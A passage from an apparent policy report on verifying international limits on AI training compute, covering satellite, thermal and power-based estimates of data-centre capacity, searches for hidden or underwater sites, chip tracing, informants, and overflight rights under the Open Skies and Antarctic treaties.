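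Satellite images do not show which chips are inside a data centre. Epoch uses company statements where they exist. Otherwise it uses a separate database to estimate which chips the owner has, and assumes that they go into service about three months after their sale. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. For most chips other than Nvidia's, it multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts accounts for 1,740 watts. The method works reasonably well for companies with published accounts and known suppliers, but it would work badly for a government that had smuggled its chips or made them in secret.

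According to the Federation, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is difficult to determine from them the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation replies that analysts can still use images to verify construction and visible equipment independently, and to make broad estimates of capacity.

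These positions are closer than they sound, since the Federation concedes that nobody can see a chip from orbit. Epoch's later results favour the Federation on power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Heim and Pilz are still right about the chips, which Epoch identifies from sales and company records rather than images. They are also right about consumption, because the cooling plant shows only how much power a site could use, and a chiller that is switched off looks much like one that is running.

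### From chips to a training run

The last step works as it did for the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example. For Colossus, take 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, roughly the H100's 16-bit peak, the same 40 percent utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

133,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

333,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Epoch believes that most leading developers now train in 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Assuming 8-bit training would double both results if utilisation stayed the same.

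Whether this range is narrow enough depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The table shows how long the site would need to reach four possible limits on a single run, using the 16-bit figures:

| Limit on one run | Time needed, low estimate | Time needed, high estimate | Could the site exceed it in 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 days | 1 day | Yes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 22 days | 9 days | Yes |
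| 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 130 days | 52 days | Unclear |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 5.9 years | 2.4 years | No |

The estimate is most useful for the highest limit, because it shows without an inspection that the site is too small to exceed that limit unless it trains jointly with other sites. For the two lowest limits, it shows only that the site is large enough to exceed them. The same would be true of every large data centre, so a verifier would have to find out what each one had been doing.

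The stated 200,000 chips could perform close to the limit of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so an error in the capacity estimate could put the site on the wrong side of the limit. Epoch's current margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, would narrow the range around 300 megawatts to between 214 and 420. That still corresponds to roughly 4 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so even the better method would not show whether the site could exceed the limit in that time.

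Outside estimates are better suited to limits on capacity, because exceeding the permitted size is itself the violation. Colossus would exceed a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site even on the low estimate, and would be within a limit of 500,000 even on the high one. With a limit of 200,000, the estimates could not settle whether it complied.

Negotiators could allow for this uncertainty by using the estimate to decide when to inspect. If the limit were 200 megawatts and the margin of error a factor of 1.4, an estimate above 280 megawatts would be good evidence of a violation, and one below 143 would be good evidence of compliance. An estimate in between would justify an inspection. But about one estimate in five falls outside that margin, or about ten in an agreement covering 50 sites, so an accusation would need more evidence than a fan count.

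### Measuring power and heat

Electricity readings are better than satellite images for checking a limit on total FLOP, because such a limit applies to the computation a site has used. Wasil and colleagues say a state could get these readings by obtaining the grid's data through espionage or by having devices installed that measure the load. They cite economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. Checking one data centre is harder because a national total doesn't show a single building's consumption. An operator could also hide the load by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

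Converting a reliable meter reading into computation is simple. In the Colossus example, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and uses 1,500 watts, or about 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 104 gigawatt-hours, which a 300-megawatt site running at full power uses in two weeks. If the site's meter recorded only 50 gigawatt-hours in three months, it could not have completed the run in that time with those chips, though it might have with chips that needed less than half the energy. A busy site would exceed 104 gigawatt-hours whatever it was computing, so at most large data centres the reading would reveal little about whether such a run had taken place.

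Satellites can detect some activity through heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from computing hardware is difficult to mask. The British company SatVu launched the HotSat-2 satellite, which has a thermal resolution of up to 3.5 metres, on 30 March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus's main buildings cover 0.07 square kilometres, or about 5,700 pixels at that resolution. That should be enough to distinguish working parts of the site from idle ones.

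SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* makes that claim for the company's images and says they also show when a new site starts up and when only part of it draws power. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company says a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. SatVu is selling these images to investors, so its claims need independent testing. It also advertises monitoring in any weather, although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light.

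Converting a thermal image into megawatts would be harder than telling whether a site is on. A cooling tower sheds much of its heat by evaporating water, so it can remove a lot of heat without becoming very hot. Wind and air temperature also change the image from day to day. The Federation lists thermal imaging of operating data centres as a subject for future research. A verifier can use such images to check whether a declared shutdown has happened, but cannot use them to measure how much a running site computes until someone has compared them with metered loads at many sites.

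### Why the workload stays hidden

A hot building with a large power supply may not be used for AI. *Space.com*'s *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes thermal images of a site whose machines mine bitcoin. Even at a confirmed AI data centre, the owner can use the same chips for different purposes. Epoch AI defines such a data centre as one that may experiment on models, train them or deploy them to users. All three uses need power and cooling, and the building can look the same from outside for each. Outsiders often do not know whose work is being run, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud providers under contracts that are frequently secret.

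Detailed power readings could offer some clues about whether a data centre is training models or serving users. In a large training run, thousands of chips tend to compute and then exchange results in step, so the site's load can rise and fall sharply within seconds. The load from serving users is more likely to peak each day when most of them are awake. But an operator can smooth out the swings from training with batteries, or run other jobs at the same time to hide them.

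Scher and Thiergart judge that classifying chip activity from power consumption is "likely difficult" when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier. They think it might become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code. The verifier could then record the power use of known training and serving jobs and compare later readings with those records. A state watching from outside has no such records from its rival's data centre.

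Some training also resembles serving. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and developers adjust it according to how well each attempt did. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, and it is largely the same work for the chips as answering customers' questions. An operator could therefore spend three months improving a model while the data centre's power readings looked much like those of one running a busy chatbot.

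## Searching for data centres that were never declared

The estimates for Colossus and the other sites all began with a known address. A verifier looking for an undeclared data centre has to search a whole country and rule out every other building in it. With that many buildings, even a low error rate produces many mistakes.

Suppose a country has ten hidden data centres among a million buildings, and a screening method detects nine in ten data centres but wrongly flags one in a thousand other buildings. It would flag nine of the data centres and about 1,000 other buildings. The verifier would then have to check more than 1,000 addresses to find those nine, and would have no way of knowing that the method had missed a tenth.

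Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three problems. The verifier has to keep monitored chips from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. For the first two, governments have a crude last resort, which is to cut the power to a monitored building or halt production at the handful of factories that make advanced chips. They can't switch off a building they don't know about, and smaller buildings show fewer signs that they hold chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for undeclared chips to fail before the other two efforts do.

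The search matters most when an agreement begins. If every new chip goes to a monitored site from then on, the stock of hidden chips can't grow, and the verifier only has to find those a state held back when it joined.

### How small a site satellites can find

The threshold of 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a program for recognising data centres that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program identified every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample evidently included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

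There is also an engineering reason to expect a limit around there. Cooling towers and their chillers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings. A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, so a row of cooling towers beside it would look odd. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

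The table shows what a searcher could see at data centres of four sizes, assuming 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The last two columns show how long each site would need to reach the lowest and highest training-run limits in the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, again at 40 percent of 16-bit peak performance.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
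|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Long rows of cooling towers or large chillers | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 80 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

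If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, satellites would provide most of the detection needed, because a site too small for them to find would need years to exceed the limit alone. If it were 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's 2025 draft, the hardware in a single container could exceed it in ten months. The draft would also put every cluster of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 to 24 kilowatts, too little for anyone to enforce that rule using satellite images of roofs.

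All of this assumes that operators aren't trying to hide their data centres. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

Other methods are of limited help. Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in centimetre detail, but they photograph only the outside, and the host can refuse them its airspace. Electricity records are useful because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings don't. But cold stores, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also have a flat load, and the United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts. This method also depends on the utility handing over its records, and an operator with his own generators doesn't appear in them.

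The number of candidates also rises steeply at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses have a similar load.

Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors could detect equipment in an underground hall hidden from cameras. They have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Combining several independent methods would narrow the list of candidate sites further than any single method. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop unilateral means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests that it considers the existing ones insufficient.

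### One large site or more than fifty small ones

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, gives a concrete example of what a search might need to find. It uses a story to recommend in detail how governments should handle advanced AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises it as a call to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down and to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. In one branch, China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of the agreement.

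At 1 kilowatt each, they need about 500 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) equates Colossus's 300 megawatts with the consumption of 250,000 households, so this project would use as much power as roughly 400,000 households. A single site of that size would be one of the most conspicuous industrial facilities in the country. China would need more than 50 sites to keep each one below 10 megawatts.

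Newer chips would reduce that number. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to use 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2028. At that rate, the same project would need 220 megawatts, which would take a little over 22 sites. But the hidden chips would probably include many older ones, because a state can only hold back chips it already has.

Splitting the project across sites slows it down, because the chips must exchange results over links between towns, which carry far less data than the cables inside a building. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers stored in two bytes each, one full exchange moves 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step lasts ten seconds, sites that exchange results after every step spend nearly all their time waiting. Exchanging results every four hours cuts the waiting to about 1 percent of the time, but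 the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

The exchanges could also help reveal an undeclared project. In ordinary training, nearly all of this traffic stays inside the building, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from intercepting communications. When a project is split, the traffic has to leave the building, and an eavesdropper on the line might notice the regular bursts of data even if they were encrypted.

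Some work can be split across sites with little loss. In reinforcement learning, for example, each site can generate its own attempts at a task and send only the results. A covert project that mostly ran existing models, or tested many small ones, would also need few exchanges between sites.

More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each of 50 sites has a 5 percent chance of being found, the verifier has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If each site's chance is 1 percent, that falls to 39 percent. These figures assume that the sites' chances are independent, but they probably aren't, because one government would hide all its sites in much the same way. A detection method that fails at the first site may therefore fail at all 50, and a verifier who has found one site will know what to look for at the others.

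Finding one small site would deprive the project of only 2 percent of its chips, but it would prove that the host had broken the agreement. The host would have to take that risk into account before splitting the project across small sites.

### Under the sea

A state could also try to hide its chips from satellites by putting them on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser consider whether a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would be feasible there, in sealed steel capsules connected to the shore by cable. They estimate it would need 150 to 200 megawatts. By comparison, the Chinese company Highlander's facility off Shanghai, which opened in May 2026 and is only partly submerged, was drawing 2.3 megawatts.

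An underwater data centre could be powered and cooled, since submarine cables already carry gigawatts and cold water removes heat better than air does, but it would be hard to maintain. Teague and colleagues point to Meta's training of Llama 3, in which a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour.

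Software can deal with many of these faults, but some require a technician to reseat a connector or clean an optical fibre, and no technician can get into a sealed capsule. Microsoft left 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and they failed at an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to bump the equipment. The experiment is weak evidence about AI training, because those servers had no GPUs and nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in the optical links. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but Teague and colleagues expect that to be expensive and to delay the training run severely.

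A searcher would have the best chance of noticing such a site during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a data centre needs. Cable ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped doing so. The capsules would have to come from yards that can build large pressure hulls, and satellite images can show activity there too. These methods only work if somebody is watching at the time. A cable that a state laid before the agreement, or alongside ordinary commercial work, might go unnoticed.

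Once the site is running, most sensors would miss it:

- Ordinary cameras can't see to a depth of 30 metres, and radar doesn't penetrate water.
- Thermal cameras could detect it in calm water, where Teague and colleagues calculate that the surface would warm by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees. In most open coastal water, the heat would disperse until the warming was smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees.
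- Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but only from about 5 to 20 kilometres away, which usually means inside the host's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency.

The maintenance that makes the idea impractical would also help to expose it, because ships would have to keep returning to the same spot.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is more likely to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building than at sea. Technicians can walk in, deliveries attract no attention, and construction needs no rare ships. This seems right, but it isn't reassuring, because although sites on land may be easier to detect once they are running, there are far more places to hide one.

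### Counting chips instead of buildings

A verifier can also search for undeclared data centres by tracing where all the chips went. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach because the supply chain is narrow, and because it doesn't matter how many buildings a state has spread its chips over if every chip is accounted for. The calculation is simple in principle, since the number of hidden chips can't exceed the number that factories have made minus the number that inspectors have located.

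The public figures are still far from that. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, manufacturers have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. Epoch set out to catalogue only the largest sites, so the low share is not evidence that the rest are hidden.

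Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The bound may not hold. A verifier who knows who bought a chip doesn't necessarily know where it is now, and a government planning to cheat could take chips from a company that bought them openly. Subtraction also magnifies errors. A 2.5 percent error in the production figure would be about 500,000 chips, about as many as the whole covert project would need if each performed like an H100.

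Smuggling quickly makes sales records unreliable for locating chips. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median exceeds the size of the covert project in *AI 2040*. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legitimate supply chain and then resold, so Epoch made separate estimates from evidence of each step. Most of these chips are presumably doing commercial work in ordinary data centres, but an inspector could not find them from sellers' records.

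Customs and trade data can help trace where some chips went. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade and government records to follow diverted chips. One company it examined, Megaspeed of Singapore, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. A discrepancy like this helps a verifier because it identifies a company to investigate and indicates how many chips are missing.

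But such records are incomplete. C4ADS covered six months of government records, counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Earlier, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock totalled about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

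Chips could also report where they are. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how trusted servers could measure the time a chip takes to answer a message. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because congestion can delay any message. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

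An operator can disconnect a chip, but the verifier still has its serial number and last known location, and can ask the owner to produce the chip. This works only for chips that have the feature and are already on the verifier's list, so it does more to prevent future diversion than to find chips that a state set aside before the agreement.

### People who know

Every hidden site needs people to run it. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's training run, a site with 10,000 chips would have an interruption about every five hours, so each of the 50 sites would need technicians on call day and night. People would also have to buy the equipment, arrange the power and guard the sites.

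Suppose that 20 people at each site understand what it's for, which makes 1,000 in all. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of informing a foreign government each year, the chance that at least one does so is roughly 10 percent in a single year and 63 percent over ten years. The numbers are invented, but they show why keeping a project secret for a decade is much riskier than keeping it secret for a few months. A government can reduce the risk by telling as few people as possible, since a technician who thinks he is maintaining an ordinary data centre has nothing to report.

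Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff likely to be effective, and note strong precedent for both. An informant can provide both an address and an explanation of what happens there, which no satellite can. That would give a verifier much better grounds for demanding entry than an image of an unusual row of chillers. However, informants may lie or be mistaken, and an engineer in an authoritarian state risks prison or worse, even if a treaty promises protection. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, so informants, like satellites, are less useful for finding them.

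Some proposals would also have verifiers track where AI researchers work. If a dozen specialists in large training runs all left their jobs and stopped publishing, an intelligence agency would want to know what they were doing.

### How long a hidden project has to stay hidden

No one expects a search to find every chip, so the practical question is how much harm the missing ones could do before they are found. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to *AI 2040*, says the scenario's planners expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly through the size of large sites and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The planners estimate that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the other 1.5 percent.

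The scenario assumes a world with about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so 1.5 percent would be 3 million. At 1 kilowatt each, they would need 3 gigawatts, or more than 300 sites if each stayed below 10 megawatts. It's hard to imagine a state hiding so many sites for ten years. The records and the physical search therefore support each other, because the more chips a state kept out of the records, the harder it would be to hide the sites that house them.

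The 500,000 chips in the scenario's covert branch would be easier to hide and amount to 0.25 percent of the world total. But the planners' median estimate of what China could divert, before accounting for the chance of detection, is about 1.5 million chips. Their estimates assume that the United States enforces the agreement competently and that China begins diverting chips only a year in advance. An earlier start or careless enforcement would leave more chips to find.

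The decade of delay depends on the covert project being short of compute. In the scenario, about half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so the project has roughly one two-hundredth as much compute as the researchers it competes with. But it can read their results, because the agreement requires companies to publish their research. The planners try to limit this advantage by having the permitted projects progress mainly through larger training runs, which a small covert project can't copy. If someone published a much more efficient way to train models, the covert project would benefit immediately and the delay could be much shorter.

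Training is likely to need fewer resources in any case. Better algorithms will force negotiators to lower the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better hardware lets the same compute fit into a smaller building, and that new training methods need less data to pass between sites. If computing capacity per watt keeps doubling about every two years, the capacity of a 10-megawatt site will double at the same rate, but the site will look the same from orbit.

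If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a particular system every year, a job that took 50 sites at the start of an agreement would fit into one in less than six years, even without new chips. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that this trend will end any agreement that has to work without trust, because once a university department's hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, anyone could be hiding a few such machines. The essay suggests that governments could slow the trend with modest measures but might need authoritarian ones to stop it. It proposes instead that they get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

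## Obtaining and using a right to fly over

A state that suspects a particular building may want a closer look than satellites give, but its aircraft can't enter the host's airspace without permission. Two treaties in force grant that permission in advance. Members of the Treaty on Open Skies accept a fixed number of observation flights over their territory each year, by planes with limited cameras. The Antarctic Treaty lets its leading members fly over any part of Antarctica, or inspect any station there, at any time. The negotiators of both treaties were concerned with armies and weapons, but their rules can be adapted to data centres.

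### A flight under the Treaty on Open Skies

Under the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002), each party has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may conduct. The active quota can't exceed the passive one, so a state must accept flights over its own territory if it wants to fly over others. The original allocation required the United States to accept 42 flights a year, Russia and Belarus 42 as a single group, Germany 12 and Portugal 2.

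No state may conduct more than half of the flights that another must accept. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of Spain, which has a quota of 4, so no single state can fly over it more than twice a year. The limit prevents one ally from using up a host's whole quota on friendly flights, although two allies together still could.

A state that has a flight to use decides when to use it, within these time limits:

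| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The observing state notifies the host and all other parties | At least 72 hours before it arrives |
| The host acknowledges the notice | Within 24 hours |
| The observing state hands over a mission plan with the route | After arrival, at least 24 hours before the flight |
| The host accepts the plan or proposes changes | Within 4 hours |
| The two sides agree on a plan, or the observing state may cancel without losing the flight from its quota | Within 8 hours |
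| Inspectors finish checking the aircraft and its sensors | At least 4 hours before the flight |
| The crew completes the flight | Within 96 hours of arrival |
| The observing state's team leaves the country | Within 24 hours of the flight |
| The observing state sends all parties a mission report | Within 7 days of leaving |

The notice lists the crew, the aircraft, the point of entry and the approximate distance, but not the route. The host therefore knows at least four days before take-off that a plane is coming, but may have only one day's warning of what the crew will photograph.

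The route may cover any point on the host's territory. The host can propose changes because of weather, airfield conditions or a breach of the treaty's rules, but no change may keep the observers from seeing a particular place. If the route crosses dangerous airspace, such as a firing range, the host can halt the firing or propose a different height, route or time.

Each airfield has a maximum flight distance, from 250 kilometres in the Faroe Islands to 6,500 at Vorkuta and Magadan in Russia. The plane must fly in straight lines between agreed points. It can't circle a target or cross its own path without the host's consent, so it normally gets one pass over each building. It must also stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any neighbouring state that isn't a party.

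The treaty permits four kinds of sensor, all of which must be commercially available to every party:

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm | One panoramic, one pointing straight down and two pointing sideways, covering up to 50 km on each side |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | Only with both sides' agreement until the end of 2005 |
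| Radar | 3 m | A strip up to 25 km wide, on one side of the plane at a time |

Resolution here means the smallest distance at which an image still shows two objects as separate. A camera's resolution gets finer as the plane descends, so each camera has a minimum height. The host can check compliance by watching the plane's altitude.

Other rules protect the host from unauthorized equipment on the plane. Other parties can take part in certifying each type of aircraft and its sensors before anyone uses it. The sensors have covers that can be removed only from outside the plane, so the crew can't film on the way in or out. The plane may not carry equipment for intercepting signals. The host may insist on supplying its own certified plane. Otherwise it can put two people on board to monitor the flight, along with an interpreter and one more monitor for each sensor control station.

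The images stay on the plane until it lands, and the film is sealed while both sides watch. If the host develops the film, it must do so within three days of the plane reaching its exit point. If the observing state develops it, the limit is ten days from leaving the country. Each side may send up to two officials to watch the other's laboratory. If the cameras produce two original negatives, the side that did not supply the plane chooses between them. Any other party can then buy copies, so a country with no observation aircraft can see what its neighbours photographed.

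### How Open Skies lost its two largest members

OSCE's *20 years of Open Skies* traces the Open Skies idea to President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal, which Moscow refused. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989, and the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating the following year. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved by the time governments signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. The treaty could not enter into force until every signatory with a quota of eight or more flights had ratified it, so Russia could delay it. It entered into force on 1 January 2002.

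The parties practised during the delay, and the United States took part in 77 trial flights before 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Flights Begin*. Russia made the first official flights in August 2002, over Britain and Germany. The German Federal Foreign Office counts more than 1,500 flights under the treaty to date.

Most of the disputes were about places the host didn't want seen. From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed exclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that a long Polish flight had disrupted civil aviation there. The treaty sets no separate limit for the exclave, and it allows flights of up to 5,000 kilometres from Kubinka, near Moscow. A plane can cross Kaliningrad only about twice in 500 kilometres, which is too few passes to cover it closely in one flight. The United States called the limit a violation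 and responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii.

The ten-kilometre border rule caused a worse dispute. Russia had recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states. Since neither was a party to the treaty, Russia said that observation planes had to stay ten kilometres from their borders. Georgia regarded both regions as its own territory and refused Russian flights. The parties have to distribute quotas by consensus, so the dispute kept all of them from flying in 2018.

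In May 2020 the United States, citing Russian violations, gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left six months later. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that researchers in Hamburg had warned that the withdrawal would be an important loss for America's European allies, most of which had no reconnaissance satellites. Russia then asked the remaining parties to guarantee that they would not pass images of its territory to Washington. The treaty makes images available to the parties and restricts their use to the treaty's purposes, but it sets no penalty for sharing them with a former member. Russia was not satisfied with the answers it received and left in December 2021.

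The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists the other 32 states as still members. Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“* reports that Bosnia and Herzegovina announced a May 2026 flight over its territory by a specially equipped German Airbus, with Croatian, French, Czech and Hungarian representatives. It announced another for September by a Romanian Antonov, in cooperation with Spain, Portugal and the Benelux countries, according to RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*. Both routes were to be settled only after the visitors reached Sarajevo, as the treaty provides. The procedures still work, but the members no longer have a right to fly over Russia, the country most of NATO wanted to watch.

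### Inspection at any time in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty, signed in 1959, has none of these quotas. Article VII (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1961) gives inspection rights to each consultative party, meaning the twelve original signatories and later members that do substantial research on the continent. Each party appoints observers from its own nationals and tells the other consultative parties their names. The observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every area, station and piece of equipment, and to ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. The consultative parties may also observe any part of Antarctica from the air at any time.

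The observers remain subject only to their own country's courts while they do this work, and their reports go to the other consultative parties. Under Article IX, states may use these rights from the day the treaty takes effect, even if the parties never agree on measures to facilitate inspections. The parties later adopted a checklist for inspectors, but *Inspections Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* notes that it leaves the underlying rights intact. A dispute like the one between Russia and Georgia could not have suspended inspections.

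Governments that would never have accepted such visits at home had several reasons to accept them in Antarctica. The treaty froze all territorial claims, so admitting an inspector didn't concede anything about who owned the land. It also banned military bases and weapons tests, so a state that complied had little to hide. The countries closest to Antarctica particularly wanted assurance that nobody would threaten them from there.

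According to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the chief American negotiator also hoped that inspections in Antarctica would provide practical experience for later agreements with Moscow. The Americans insisted that each state be able to inspect alone, because they had found it difficult to organise inspections with several countries during the Korean War.

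Consultative parties carried out 60 inspections between 1963 and early 2020, or about one a year. For its 2020 inspection, the United States gave other parties the inspectors' names in December 2019 but did not say where they were going. As a courtesy, it told the three stations they would visit, one of them a Chinese station still under construction, about 36 hours before the team reached the first. The team saw every part of the stations and found no violations. The team's leader wrote the CSIS article, so he is not a neutral judge of how well the inspection went, but the treaty's text supports his account of the inspectors' powers.

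An AI data centre has almost none of the features that made Article VII acceptable. It stands on undisputed territory, it may serve the host's armed forces, and even a fully compliant operator has trade secrets. Distance also limits inspections in Antarctica without a quota, whereas a foreign government could fly over a data centre every week unless a quota prevented it. An agreement on AI sites would probably need limits as detailed as those in the Open Skies Treaty. It could also borrow the Antarctic Treaty's rule that each state can use its rights without waiting for everyone to agree on the arrangements.

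### What a plane adds over a data centre

Southwings, a group of volunteer pilots, flew over xAI's Colossus site in Memphis for the Southern Environmental Law Center. Photographs from the flight, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to 31 March 2025, showed 35 gas turbines. According to the Federation, permits covered only 15. Residents complained, xAI began to remove turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

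The turbines supplemented the grid, which in May 2025 was supplying only half of the 300 megawatts that xAI had requested. The photographs could establish only how many turbines were on the site, not whether they were running. They also couldn't establish whether xAI had broken the law, because that depended on its permits.

The Federation says that someone could have counted the turbines from a purchased satellite image, which is probably right, since turbines are large and these stood in the open. The flight's advantage was that someone with a specific question could send a plane to answer it. A foreign government would have needed American permission to do the same.

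A plane is more useful when the equipment is partly covered. Suppose an operator builds a flat roof three metres above the tops of a row of chillers and leaves the sides open. A camera directly overhead would show only the roof. A camera at an angle of 20 degrees above the horizon could show about eight metres in under the edge, which may be enough to count the units. A plane flying at five kilometres would have that view from about 14 kilometres away. A satellite can also look sideways, but at that angle and an altitude of 500 kilometres it would be about 1,200 kilometres from the site, looking through much more haze.

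The Open Skies limit of 30 centimetres would remove much of this advantage. Commercial satellites already offer 25 centimetres, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This comparison slightly overstates what satellites can resolve, because their resolution usually refers to the size of a pixel, and a camera can't reliably separate two objects only one pixel apart. Still, a flight under the existing rules would add little detail to the satellite images anyone can buy.

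Finer detail would improve estimates of cooling capacity, which depend partly on the diameter of the fans. A fan 90 centimetres across spans three pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel and nine at 10 centimetres. Overestimating the diameter by one pixel would inflate the fan's estimated area by 78 percent in the coarser image and 23 percent in the finer one. Detail also decreases with distance. When the plane is 20 degrees above the horizon, it is almost three times as far from the chillers as when directly overhead, so a camera that resolves 10 centimetres straight down would resolve about 30 centimetres at that angle.

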